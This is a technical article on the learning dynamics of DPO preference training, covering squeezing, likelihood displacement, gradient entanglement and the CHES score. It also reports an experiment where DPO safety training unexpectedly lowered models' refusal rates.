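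A second experiment varied the amount of SFT before DPO. With the same learning rate in both stages, most likelihoods fell much faster during DPO than during SFT. They also fell faster during DPO when the model had been through ten epochs of SFT rather than one. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to squeezing, since longer SFT leaves the predictions more peaked and the rejected responses less likely. The result is consistent with that explanation, but longer SFT also changes a model in other ways that could have contributed.

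DPO reduces the weight on each pair as its margin grows, which weakens the push against the rejected response. But that margin is relative to the reference model, so a rejected response that was already very unlikely before DPO starts with a weight of one half, like any other. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which extends the analysis to models that process images as well as text, finds that this reduction is too weak even later in training. It attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", pairs whose loss is already small but whose rejected response still contributes a disproportionately large and noisy gradient.

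### Could squeezing make a model repeat itself?

Language models sometimes repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing makes this more likely. If the top token at each position gains probability, random sampling becomes closer to always picking the top token, and the model is more likely to keep repeating common words and phrases. The top token need not be a good choice, and often reflects patterns learned before DPO.

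Their evidence for this is two printed samples. In one, the model thanks the user and wishes them a good day over and over. In the other, advice about exercise turns into a long string of near-identical "What if" questions. They report that such outputs were less common when the SFT stage also included the rejected responses, but they give no counts.

They generated answers to 1,000 test questions with each model and left degenerate answers out of the comparisons, which reduced the number of comparisons only slightly. Repetition was therefore probably uncommon in those models, even though their predictions had become much more peaked. They did not test whether the samples with the most peaked predictions were also the repetitive ones.

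### Three properties of the DPO loss

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *3D-Properties*. They describe three tendencies: the likelihood of rejected responses drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing those responses, and probability disperses to responses outside the dataset.

Their argument starts by differentiating the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two whole responses, $\pi_c$ for the chosen one and $\pi_r$ for the rejected one:

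$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} / \partial \pi_r}{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} / \partial \pi_c} = -\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_r}$$

If the chosen response is a thousand times as likely as the rejected one, the gradient on the rejected probability $\pi_r$ is a thousand times as large as the gradient on the chosen probability $\pi_c$. As $\pi_r$ approaches zero, the gradient on it goes to infinity (for $\beta$ below 1) and the gradient on $\pi_c$ goes to zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that training stops improving the chosen response and mainly suppresses the rejected one. Because the two responses share many tokens and patterns, the probability of the chosen response is then likely to fall too.

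The imbalance and the infinite gradient come largely from differentiating with respect to probability. Training changes parameters, which affect probabilities through the logits, and a rare response needs a large change in its logits for even a tiny change in its probability, so the infinite gradient does not produce an infinitely large update. With respect to log-likelihoods, the two terms of the DPO gradient have equal weights, and both weights shrink as the margin grows. An appendix to the paper similarly shows that the gradients on individual token logits are of the same scale for both responses, though Yan and colleagues maintain that the imbalance still matters over whole sequences.

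They also trained a small network on 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, of which 4 were chosen, 4 were rejected and 2 never appeared in the preference data. Each chosen or rejected response started with a probability of 0.12, which left a total of 0.04 for the two unseen responses. Over 500 epochs, the chosen responses first gained probability and then lost some of it to the unseen ones.

This differs from simple squeezing, since the responses that eventually gained probability started out as the least likely. Softmax alone can't explain it either. If each prompt had its own logits that could move independently, DPO would raise the chosen logit, lower the rejected one and leave the rest unchanged, so the chosen response's probability would never fall. The late decline probably comes from weights that the network shares across prompts and responses. The toy model has only two unseen responses,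 so it can't show whether probability spreads widely or concentrates on a few responses.

The results from real language models are more mixed than the theory. Yan and colleagues ran one epoch of DPO on mathematics problems, taking each side of the pair either from Baichuan2-33B, the model in training, or from elsewhere. The average log-probabilities per token changed as follows:

| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Chosen, before → after | Rejected, before → after |
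|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | The model itself | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 |
| Dataset solutions | The model itself | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 |
| The model itself | A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 |
| Dataset solutions | A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 |

The likelihood of the rejected responses fell in all four cases, and fell least when the model had written both the chosen and rejected responses. The chosen responses became less likely only in that fully on-policy case, which also produced the best test scores, and became more likely in the other three. A 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern of rises and falls. One epoch of DPO therefore doesn't always make the chosen response less likely, and a small decline isn't a reliable sign of damage. Yan and colleagues say that their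 toy model deliberately amplifies effects that are harder to see in practice, partly by training on the same few examples many times.

### Squeezing as a matter of curvature

The squeezing effect describes how probabilities move after one step. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) follow the whole error signal (the predicted distribution minus the target) from one step to the next, using the same kind of linear classifier as Ren and Sutherland.

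Their analysis depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the logits move in a given direction. For a softmax, the matrix of curvatures has entries

$$H_{ij} = p_i\,\big(\mathbb{1}[i = j] - p_j\big)$$

and its eigenvectors are directions in which the error can grow or shrink independently over a small step. If $e$ is the size of the error along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, one ordinary SFT step multiplies it by about $1 - \eta\lambda$, while one penalty multiplies it by about $1 + \eta\lambda$. (Here $\eta$ includes a factor for the size of the input features.) SFT therefore corrects errors fastest in the most curved directions. A penalty makes the predictions run away from the penalised option, and they run fastest in those same directions.

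For the four tokens in the earlier example, the highest curvature is about 0.37, in a direction that mainly trades A off against B. With a step size of 0.1, each penalty would increase the error in that direction by about 3.7%. This helps to explain why a penalty on D can change the balance between two other tokens so much. As A's probability approaches 1, every entry in the matrix approaches zero, so the runaway slows.

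Luo and colleagues tested where the probability goes in a toy model with three classes. They trained it on class 0 for ten epochs, as a stand-in for SFT, and then penalised class 1. The error grew rapidly in both available directions, and only class 0 gained probability. They also tracked chosen, rejected and most-confident responses during DPO on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B. Sharpness-aware training, which is meant to damp the error growth, kept the most-confident responses from gaining probability. This supports the idea that the growth drives those gains, but the method also pushes chosen responses up more strongly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

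Luo and colleagues describe curvature as the root cause of squeezing. Their account is perhaps better seen as a more detailed description of the same softmax arithmetic, covering every option, not just the penalised one and the most likely one. It also keeps the assumption that the input features stay fixed, and it treats the upward and downward pushes separately.

### What a single step leaves out

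DPO always combines the penalty on the rejected response with a term that favours the chosen one. At the first position where the two responses differ, the two terms together change only the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens. In the four-token example, if B is chosen, D is rejected and both terms have a step size of 1, the probabilities of A, B, C and D become about 0.429, 0.486, 0.072 and 0.013. B overtakes A, whereas the penalty on D alone extended A's lead.

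In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove that in the linear setting Ren and Sutherland used, with fixed features and single-token responses, the chosen response never loses probability under the full loss, because the positive term counteracts the squeezing. Squeezing therefore cannot fully explain likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen response's likelihood. They argue that a full explanation must include how the model's internal representations change during training.

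Ren accepts that the effects cancel in a single step on a shared context, but points out that most of a response comes after the two responses diverge. From there, the negative term acts on contexts that contain the rejected response's words, and no positive term acts on exactly the same contexts. The cancellation weakens as the responses become more different, so squeezing can build up along the sequence.

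To test this, Ren trained a tiny model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16 and fixed random features. The positive and negative sequences were equally long and consisted of tokens drawn uniformly at random. Training on positive sequences alone flattened the model's predictions, while training on both kinds together made them more peaked. Ren concludes that positive gradients spread probability across tokens and negative gradients concentrate it.

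The experiment shows that pairing the two terms doesn't always prevent sharpening, but it is weaker evidence that squeezing was the cause. Positive training on uniformly random tokens should flatten the predictions anyway, because the distribution that best fits those tokens is flat. Unlike real chosen and rejected responses, which differ systematically, the positive and negative tokens came from the same distribution. Their effects therefore cancel on average, and random differences between the two sets may have produced some of the peaks.

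The softmax derivation covers only the context where the penalty is applied, but a real network shares parameters across contexts, so part of the change spreads to other contexts through the kernel. Ren uses this to explain why chosen responses eventually become less likely. Each chosen response gets a strong upward push from its own training example and a weaker downward push from the rejected response to the same prompt. It also gets a faint downward push from the rejected responses to every other prompt in the dataset, and Ren argues that thousands of these can add up to more than the upward push. The argument relies on the expected size of these influences. The experiments did not measure their total or separate it from the effect of the rejected response to the same prompt.

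## Why does the preferred answer often become less likely too?

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-likelihoods, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training starts from the reference model, which gives a loss of 0.693. If the chosen response's natural log-likelihood then falls by 5 and the rejected response's by 15, $m$ rises from 0 to 10 and the loss falls to 0.313, even though the chosen response is now about 150 times less likely.

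Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses while training reduces the preference loss. The arithmetic shows that displacement is possible, but not why it should be common. Every DPO update pushes the chosen response's likelihood up, so something else must outweigh that push when the likelihood falls.

### How a penalty on one response lowers another

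Write $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ for the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, and $g_c$ and $g_r$ for their gradients with respect to the model's parameters. A preference update moves the parameters in the direction $d_c g_c - d_r g_r$, where the weights $d_c$ and $d_r$ come from the loss function. A small move changes each log-likelihood by the dot product of the move with that log-likelihood's gradient. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, use this to write the rates of change during training as

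$$\frac{d\ell_c}{dt} = d_c\,\|g_c\|^2 - d_r\,\langle g_c, g_r\rangle, \qquad \frac{d\ell_r}{dt} = d_c\,\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - d_r\,\|g_r\|^2$$

The term $d_c\|g_c\|^2$ is the direct effect of training on the chosen response, and it always raises that response's likelihood. The term $-d_r\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$ is a side effect of penalizing the rejected response. If the same parameter changes make both responses more likely, the dot product is positive and the penalty lowers the chosen response's likelihood. Chen and colleagues report that the dot product is typically positive in finetuning.

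SFT has no penalty on the rejected response, so $d_r$ is zero. Training makes the chosen response more likely, and a positive dot product makes the rejected response more likely too, as in Hong and colleagues' experiment. When a method does penalize the rejected response, the same overlap can make the chosen response less likely.

In DPO, both weights equal $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, so the chosen response becomes less likely whenever $\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$. The table gives three invented examples, with changes in units of the step size times this common weight.

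| $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$ | $\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The margin grows in every row, because its rate of change is proportional to $\|g_c - g_r\|^2$. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, had earlier derived these three cases for a single gradient step and called the coupling "gradient entanglement". They point out that a rise in both likelihoods can also be a problem, because a growing margin doesn't guarantee that the model is becoming less likely to write an unsafe rejected response. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, they saw both likelihoods rise in one run and fall in another.

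The chosen response becomes less likely only when $\rho\,\|g_r\| > \|g_c\|$, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the chosen gradient $g_c$ and the rejected gradient $g_r$. Since a cosine cannot exceed one, similar gradients are not enough, and the rejected gradient must also be larger. With a cosine of 0.8, for example, it must be more than 1.25 times as large. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient often is larger. One likely reason is length, since a response's gradient is a sum over its tokens. Another is earlier SFT on the chosen responses, which shrinks the prediction errors that determine the size of their gradients.

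These equations describe one pair at one moment, while a real training run adds the effects of thousands of other pairs. They also leave out every response except the chosen and rejected ones. So the drag can explain only why the chosen response becomes less likely, not which other responses become more likely, although Chen and colleagues say that it explains the squeezing effect.

Gradient entanglement also provides a common way to express the other explanations, rather than competing with them. For a small enough step on a single pair, its condition holds whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely, whatever the cause. A fuller explanation has to show why the two answers' gradients overlap so much, or why the rejected answer's gradient is so large.

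### Pairs that share most of their wording

One proposed reason is that the preferred and rejected responses are nearly identical. According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) found that preferred responses became less likely during DPO when the pairs had a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one response into the other.

When the chosen and rejected responses differ by one word, DPO works as intended at that word but can make the words after it less likely. Suppose the chosen response is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment". The model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative". The term for the chosen response raises the logit of "sentiment" by 0.1 times the step size, while the term for the rejected response lowers it by 0.2 times the step size. Because the two contexts are almost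 the same, each change largely carries over to the other context. If the changes carry over fully, the logit of "sentiment" falls by 0.1 times the step size in both contexts.

Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this for responses that differ by one token. Following Pal and colleagues, they assume that the model gives each shared later token at least as much probability after the chosen token as after the rejected one. Then, to a first approximation, the tokens before the difference keep the same probability, the chosen token becomes more likely, and no later token does. The longer the shared ending, the more the chosen response's probability can fall. Without this assumption, the later tokens could become more likely too, if the model gave them more probability after the rejected token.

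They tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gave the right label and the rejected one gave the opposite. The chosen response became more likely when the responses were just the label. It became less likely when "sentiment" followed the label, and its likelihood fell further when "sentiment based on my judgement" did.

The gradients matched the theory's predictions. For single-word responses, their cosine similarity soon became negative and remained negative. For longer responses, it was positive and increased with the length of the shared ending. When shared words appeared on both sides of the label, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, but those for some of the identical words were almost parallel.

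These tests are good evidence that shared endings can cause displacement, since little else varied between them. But the two answers in most preference pairs differ by more than one word, so the tests don't show how much of the displacement in ordinary datasets comes from shared endings.

### A reference model that already fits the chosen responses

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that the usual training recipe makes the fall unavoidable. Developers often run SFT on the chosen responses and use the resulting model as the reference model for DPO. For any model $\pi$ that DPO then produces,

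$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = -D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

Any change to the model's output distribution lowers the average log-likelihood of the reference model's own samples, because a KL divergence is positive unless the two distributions are identical. For example, if the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, one log-likelihood rises by 0.59 and the other falls by 1.61, so the average falls by 0.51. If SFT has fitted the reference model to the chosen responses so closely that they are effectively its own samples, their average log-likelihood has to fall too.

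The argument would apply equally to further SFT on different data, because it doesn't involve a negative gradient. It also doesn't determine the size of the fall, which could be tiny if DPO barely changes the model. With RLHF, the fall could still be large despite the KL penalty, because the penalty averages over the trained model's samples rather than the reference model's.

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR with and without SFT before DPO. With SFT, the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely than under the reference model. Without SFT, their average likelihood showed little trend, and the chosen responses stayed above their starting likelihood. This is evidence that SFT contributes to the drop, but it does not show that the KL argument explains why, because SFT also makes the gradients of the chosen responses smaller, which would produce the same pattern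 through gradient entanglement.

Tajwar and colleagues object that the argument's main condition rarely holds. In many pipelines, both responses in a pair are samples from the reference model. The identity then requires the average log-likelihood over chosen and rejected responses to fall, but the chosen ones can still become more likely if the log-likelihood of the rejected ones falls by more. Even when developers run SFT on the chosen responses alone, the model may not reproduce their distribution exactly. Tajwar and colleagues note that chosen responses often become less likely anyway, and conclude that several factors must contribute.

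### Small models and large datasets

Tajwar and colleagues emphasise the role of the model's capacity, the amount of data, and how different the two responses are. A model with many parameters and few prompts can adjust the likelihood of each response almost independently, but as the number of prompts grows, updates for one response increasingly interfere with others.

Tajwar and colleagues used a toy problem to illustrate how preferred responses can become less likely. Each response consisted of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. They trained with IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between preferred and rejected responses instead of an ever-growing one. When the dataset was small, IPO made preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. As they added prompts, the preferred responses also became less likely, and the probability shifted to responses outside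 the dataset.

They also compared DPO with SFT on the chosen responses for two language models, measuring the likelihoods of held-out responses. The AlpacaFarm experiment used Pythia-1.4B and response pairs sampled from its reference model. The UltraFeedback experiment used Mistral-7B and pairs from several other models, such as a GPT-4 response paired with a GPT-3.5 response.

| Model and dataset | Method | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
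|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, AlpacaFarm | DPO | Less likely | Less likely |
| Pythia-1.4B, AlpacaFarm | SFT | More likely | More likely |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | DPO | More likely | Less likely |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | SFT | More likely | More likely |

DPO produced a larger margin between chosen and rejected responses than SFT in both experiments, even where it made the chosen responses less likely. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that DPO could make the chosen responses more likely on UltraFeedback because the responses in each pair differed more in meaning and the model had enough capacity to separate them.

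That is plausible, but the two experiments differed in model size, dataset, earlier SFT and the source of the responses, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The KL argument doesn't settle it either. Pythia's pairs came from its own reference model, so by that argument their average likelihood should have fallen under any further training, yet SFT raised the likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses. The measured responses therefore can't have fully represented the reference model's distribution, and the KL argument alone doesn't explain why DPO made them less likely. It also can't be used to predict the result on UltraFeedback, where the pairs came from other models.

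Razin and colleagues worked out how training on one preference pair affects another when every response is a single token. If the two prompts have similar internal representations, training on the second pair makes the first pair's chosen token less likely when the second pair rejects that token. It can also do this when the pairs share no tokens, if the model, given the first prompt, already assigns more probability to the second pair's chosen token than to its rejected one. Training then raises the more likely token and lowers the less likely one, which leaves less probability for all other tokens, including the first pair's chosen one. More data can therefore make displacement worse even when the preferences don't conflict.

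### Displacement with one prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues then ran an experiment without shared endings or large datasets, using models with up to eight billion parameters. Each prompt asked the model whether it would say a given statement from the Persona dataset. After one epoch of SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with one token as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. They repeated this for up to ten prompts per pair of tokens and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose.

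The chosen token's probability fell during training in every run. The table shows the largest drop between any two steps, averaged over runs, and the change from the start of training to step 100 where an appendix lists it.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Change from start to step 100 | Notable tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
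| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | +0.18 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Not listed for most runs | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | +0.71 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | +0.84 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Not listed | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | +0.86 | Maybe, No, Never |

The experiment shows that displacement can occur without a shared ending, limited model capacity or earlier SFT. One-token responses have no shared ending, and a model with eight billion parameters has ample capacity for one prompt. When Razin and colleagues skipped SFT and trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" still fell from 0.94 to 0.10 at one point in training. Any of these conditions may still make displacement more likely or more severe.

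However, in at least four of the six cases in the table, the chosen token was still more likely at step 100 than at the start, despite the fall. With OLMo-1B and "Yes" over "No", for instance, the chosen token's probability rose sharply in the first few steps and then lost most of that gain. These cases are still displacement in the sense that the chosen token became less likely while the loss kept falling.

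Much of the probability also went to harmless variants of the chosen token, such as "yes" without a capital letter or "Yes" with a space before it. DPO can move probability towards the opposite of the chosen answer, but in these runs the shift was brief. Tokens with an opposite or different meaning were among those that gained the most at step 5, but not at steps 25 or 100. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 almost all the gain was in "no".

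These results seem to conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues, who found that single-word responses became more likely. The results differ partly because Razin and colleagues highlight the largest fall in likelihood, while Yuan and colleagues plot the whole course of training. Yuan and colleagues' theory for the single-word case also assumes that the model's internal representation of the prompt stays fixed, which rules out displacement.

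### Why "Yes" can gain when training favours "No" over "Never"

A language model converts the prompt and the preceding tokens into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector $W_z$, and its logit is the dot product of $W_z$ and $h$. Razin and colleagues treat $h$ and the unembeddings as freely trainable, which ignores how the network computes $h$.

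When DPO trains on a single-token pair, it moves $h$ in the direction $W_c - W_r$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Every token whose vector points in a similar direction gains, whatever it means. The log-probability of the chosen token then changes in proportion to

$$\Big\langle W_c - \sum_z p_z W_z,\ W_c - W_r \Big\rangle + (1 - p_c + p_r)\,\|h\|^2$$

where $p_z$ is the current probability of token $z$. The part with $\|h\|^2$ comes from changes to the unembeddings and is never negative. The dot product comes from the movement of $h$ and can be negative when other likely tokens gain more from that movement than the chosen one does.

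As an invented example, suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with the following vectors:

| Token | Vector | Probability before | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (4, 3) | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| No (chosen) | (−4, 2) | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Never (rejected) | (−4, −2) | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The first number separates affirmative from negative answers, and the second might reflect how common each word is as a short reply. "No" and "Never" are equally negative, so subtracting their vectors cancels the first number and leaves (0, 4). Training therefore moves $h$ towards common short replies, and "Yes" is an even more common short reply than "No". After one step with a step size of 0.1, "No" has lost probability and "Yes" has gained it, although "No" has become even more likely relative to "Never".

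Real vectors have thousands of dimensions without such clear meanings, but Razin and colleagues found a similar geometry in them. For every model and pair of tokens in the experiment, most of $W_c - W_r$ was perpendicular to $W_c$. Moving $h$ along that perpendicular part doesn't change the chosen token's logit but can raise the logits of unrelated or opposite tokens. This explains how the probability could move to "Yes", though it doesn't predict how long it would stay there.

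### Predicting which pairs will cause displacement

For responses longer than one token, the hidden embeddings at each position also matter. Razin and colleagues condensed their effect into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}(y_c, y_r) = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \|H_c\|^2, \qquad H_c = \sum_k h_{x,\, y_{c,<k}}, \quad H_r = \sum_k h_{x,\, y_{r,<k}}$$

Here $H_c$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score predicts more displacement. The formula has the same form as the condition for displacement under DPO, but uses summed hidden embeddings instead of gradients. Unlike the gradient condition, it requires only one forward pass through the data.

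The score simplifies the full derivation, in which every pair of positions has its own coefficient. This coefficient depends on the model's prediction errors at those positions and can be negative. Razin and colleagues found that more than 69% of the coefficients were positive on average, and set every coefficient to one.

To test the score, they used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, then took subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest. They ran DPO on each subset separately, using OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores always showed a larger fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses. The lowest-scoring subsets showed a rise. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar.

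In the same test, neither edit distance nor the similarity of the two responses' final hidden embeddings predicted displacement. When Razin and colleagues selected pairs by those measures, the chosen responses became more likely in almost every subset. So although near-identical wording caused displacement in Yuan and colleagues' controlled tests, it does not seem to be the main cause in these more varied datasets. Each run lasted only 16 updates, and longer training might produce more displacement in all subsets.

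Part of the score's success may come from length. The dot product of two hidden embeddings is nearly always positive in current models, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to $\langle H_c, H_r\rangle$. The rejected response was often longer than the chosen one in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring pairs. This fits the gradient condition, since longer responses tend to have larger gradients. But the comparison did not include length on its own, so it is unclear how much the hidden embeddings add beyond a token count. In their next experiment, Razin and colleagues divided the sums by response length to avoid favouring long or short responses.

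### Training to refuse that led to fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic when they are substantially worse. For example, a chatbot gets no worse if probability shifts from one polite explanation to another. In mathematics, where few responses are correct, almost any displacement is catastrophic. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, because DPO has improved many models at that task.

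They looked for catastrophic displacement in safety training, where it is easy to tell whether a response is a refusal. They started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. They sampled two responses from the model for each of several hundred unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or non-refusal, and they ranked refusals above non-refusals. When both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the better one.

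After one epoch of DPO, refusal rates on the training prompts had fallen sharply, with similar falls on held-out prompts:

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and compliant answers were never preferred over refusals in the data. DPO lowered the likelihood of the rejected refusals relative to the chosen ones, but the likelihood of the chosen refusals also fell, and some of the lost probability moved to compliant answers. The model itself had generated the pairs, so drawing the rejected responses from the starting model was not enough to prevent this.

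Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher length-normalised CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Razin and colleagues trained models on the two-refusal pairs alone and on the two-non-refusal pairs alone, and refusal rates fell in both cases. The drop after training on two-refusal pairs fits their explanation well. The drop after training on two-non-refusal pairs is more puzzling, because making compliant answers less likely might seem to make refusals more likely. Presumably other compliant answers became more likely instead, but the CHES score doesn't predict which responses will become more likely.

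The drop might have been smaller with a lower learning rate, since Razin and colleagues chose the largest one at which the loss still fell over the epoch. They do not claim that DPO generally has this effect on safety.

They then compared three ways to avoid the drop:

- They added an SFT term for the chosen response to the DPO loss, which adds a multiple of $\|g_c\|^2$ to that response's rate of change. They tried several weights for this term and kept the one with the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. It prevented the drop.
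- They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which left fewer than 20 pairs. This raised refusal rates by more than the SFT term did.
- They replaced the model's own responses with refusals and non-refusals that other models had written and people had labelled. The chosen responses became more likely and refusal rates did not drop, although this run used a learning rate only a fifth as high.

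Training on less data could make the drop smaller but could not by itself raise refusal rates, so the model must have learned something useful from the pairs that remained after filtering. A simpler filter that discards every pair with two responses of the same type might work about as well, because those pairs tended to have the highest CHES scores. Filtering by CHES score helped when Razin and colleagues kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

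## When does penalising answers beat supervised finetuning, and must they be the model's own?

DPO made models refuse less often in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but it has improved many other models. Penalties seem to help most when the model rarely writes the best answers. When good answers are already common, supervised finetuning often does about as well.

The main evidence comes from Tajwar and colleagues, who varied on-policy sampling and the negative gradient separately. They also varied how likely the best responses were under the reference model.

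### Good answers that the model rarely writes

Their simplest test reused the toy problem from their likelihood experiment, a bandit problem (a task with a single decision and an immediate reward) with ten-token responses. A transformer with 0.9 million parameters generated each response, and the reward was the average score of its tokens. The reference model was more likely to generate low-numbered tokens. One scoring rule peaked at token 20, which the reference model generated often, and another at token 70, which it seldom generated. The rewards were known exactly, so errors in a reward model could not affect the results.

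One experiment compared four methods on fixed samples from the reference model. The two without a penalty were SFT on the best of ten samples and reward-weighted regression (RWR), which is SFT with a weight on each sample that grows exponentially with its reward. The two with a penalty were IPO and a version of best-of-ten SFT that also penalised the nine discarded samples. The methods with a penalty produced better policies. Adding the penalty to best-of-ten SFT closed most of its gap with IPO, which is good evidence that the penalty, rather than some other feature of IPO, made the difference.

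The advantage over RWR was smaller when the reward peaked at token 20. With the same reward, best-of-ten SFT beat IPO in a simpler version with one-token responses. The added penalty was also unstable because its loss can fall without limit, so Tajwar and colleagues applied it only to responses whose probability was above a threshold.

They then trained language models on three tasks that rewarded a particular response length:

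- In Min Length, shorter was always better, so the best responses were very unlikely under the reference model.
- In Mode Length, the ideal was 203, the average length in the dataset, which the reference model already produced often.
- Skew Length also rewarded short responses, but 95% of the preference data consisted of responses cut to randomly drawn, mostly short lengths. The data therefore looked quite unlike the reference model's own writing.

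DPO clearly beat SFT on the chosen responses in Min Length and Skew Length, and the two performed about equally in Mode Length.

With real preference data, DPO again improved on the reference model much more than SFT on the chosen responses did, both for Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm and for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. A reward model judged the responses in place of humans. These experiments did not vary how likely the good responses were, so only the small tasks directly test whether the benefit of a penalty depends on that likelihood. Preference labels tend to favour long answers, from which Tajwar and colleagues infer that the good responses were unlikely.

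Some arithmetic helps to explain the pattern. Suppose the reference model writes two responses to a prompt and a judge picks the better one. The chance that the chosen response is $y$ is

$$p_{\text{chosen}}(y) = 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,P(y \text{ beats a random sample}) \le 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

If SFT fits the chosen responses perfectly, it can at most double any response's probability. A response with a probability of one in a thousand can reach only two in a thousand, however good it is. Keeping the best of ten samples raises that limit to ten in a thousand. Such an increase may be enough if good responses are already common, but it is far too small if they are rare.

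DPO has no such limit. At its optimum, the odds between two responses change by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their rewards. If the difference is 1, judges prefer the better response only 73% of the time, but with $\beta = 0.1$ DPO multiplies the odds in favour of that response by about 22,000. DPO can therefore greatly amplify a weak or mistaken preference.

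The limit on SFT applies only when the reference model wrote the responses, so it does not explain everything. In Skew Length, the data already contained many short responses. SFT could learn to copy the lengths of the chosen responses, while DPO could keep moving away from the longer response in each pair.

### Fresh samples and penalties together

SFT can also get around the limit with on-policy sampling. If the developer draws new samples after each round, each round can double a good response's probability, so a response that starts at one in a thousand needs at least ten rounds to become nearly certain.

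Tajwar and colleagues tested the value of fresh samples by varying how many responses they sampled from the model at a time. With larger batches, more of the updates used responses from an outdated model. Fresher samples sped up learning and improved results in the bandit problem, Min Length and Skew Length, but made little difference in Mode Length. They also helped on AlpacaFarm with both RWR and REINFORCE (the basic policy-gradient method).

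Reusing samples did less harm than these results might suggest. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, probably because its clipping stops updates from samples that have become too outdated. Best-of-N SFT improved with a second pass, but many passes hurt it.

The next table compares methods that used fresh samples, penalties or both. The bandit rewards are for the rule that peaked at token 70. Lower is better in the two length tasks, and numbers in brackets show the spread.

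| Method | Fresh samples? | Penalty? | Bandit reward | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO on fixed data | No | Yes | 0.82 (0.04) | 1.0 (0.0) | 11.8 (14.0) |
| RWR | Yes | No | 0.88 (0.01) | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.8 (9.3) |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 (0.01) | 20.5 (25.4) | 15.8 (11.1) |
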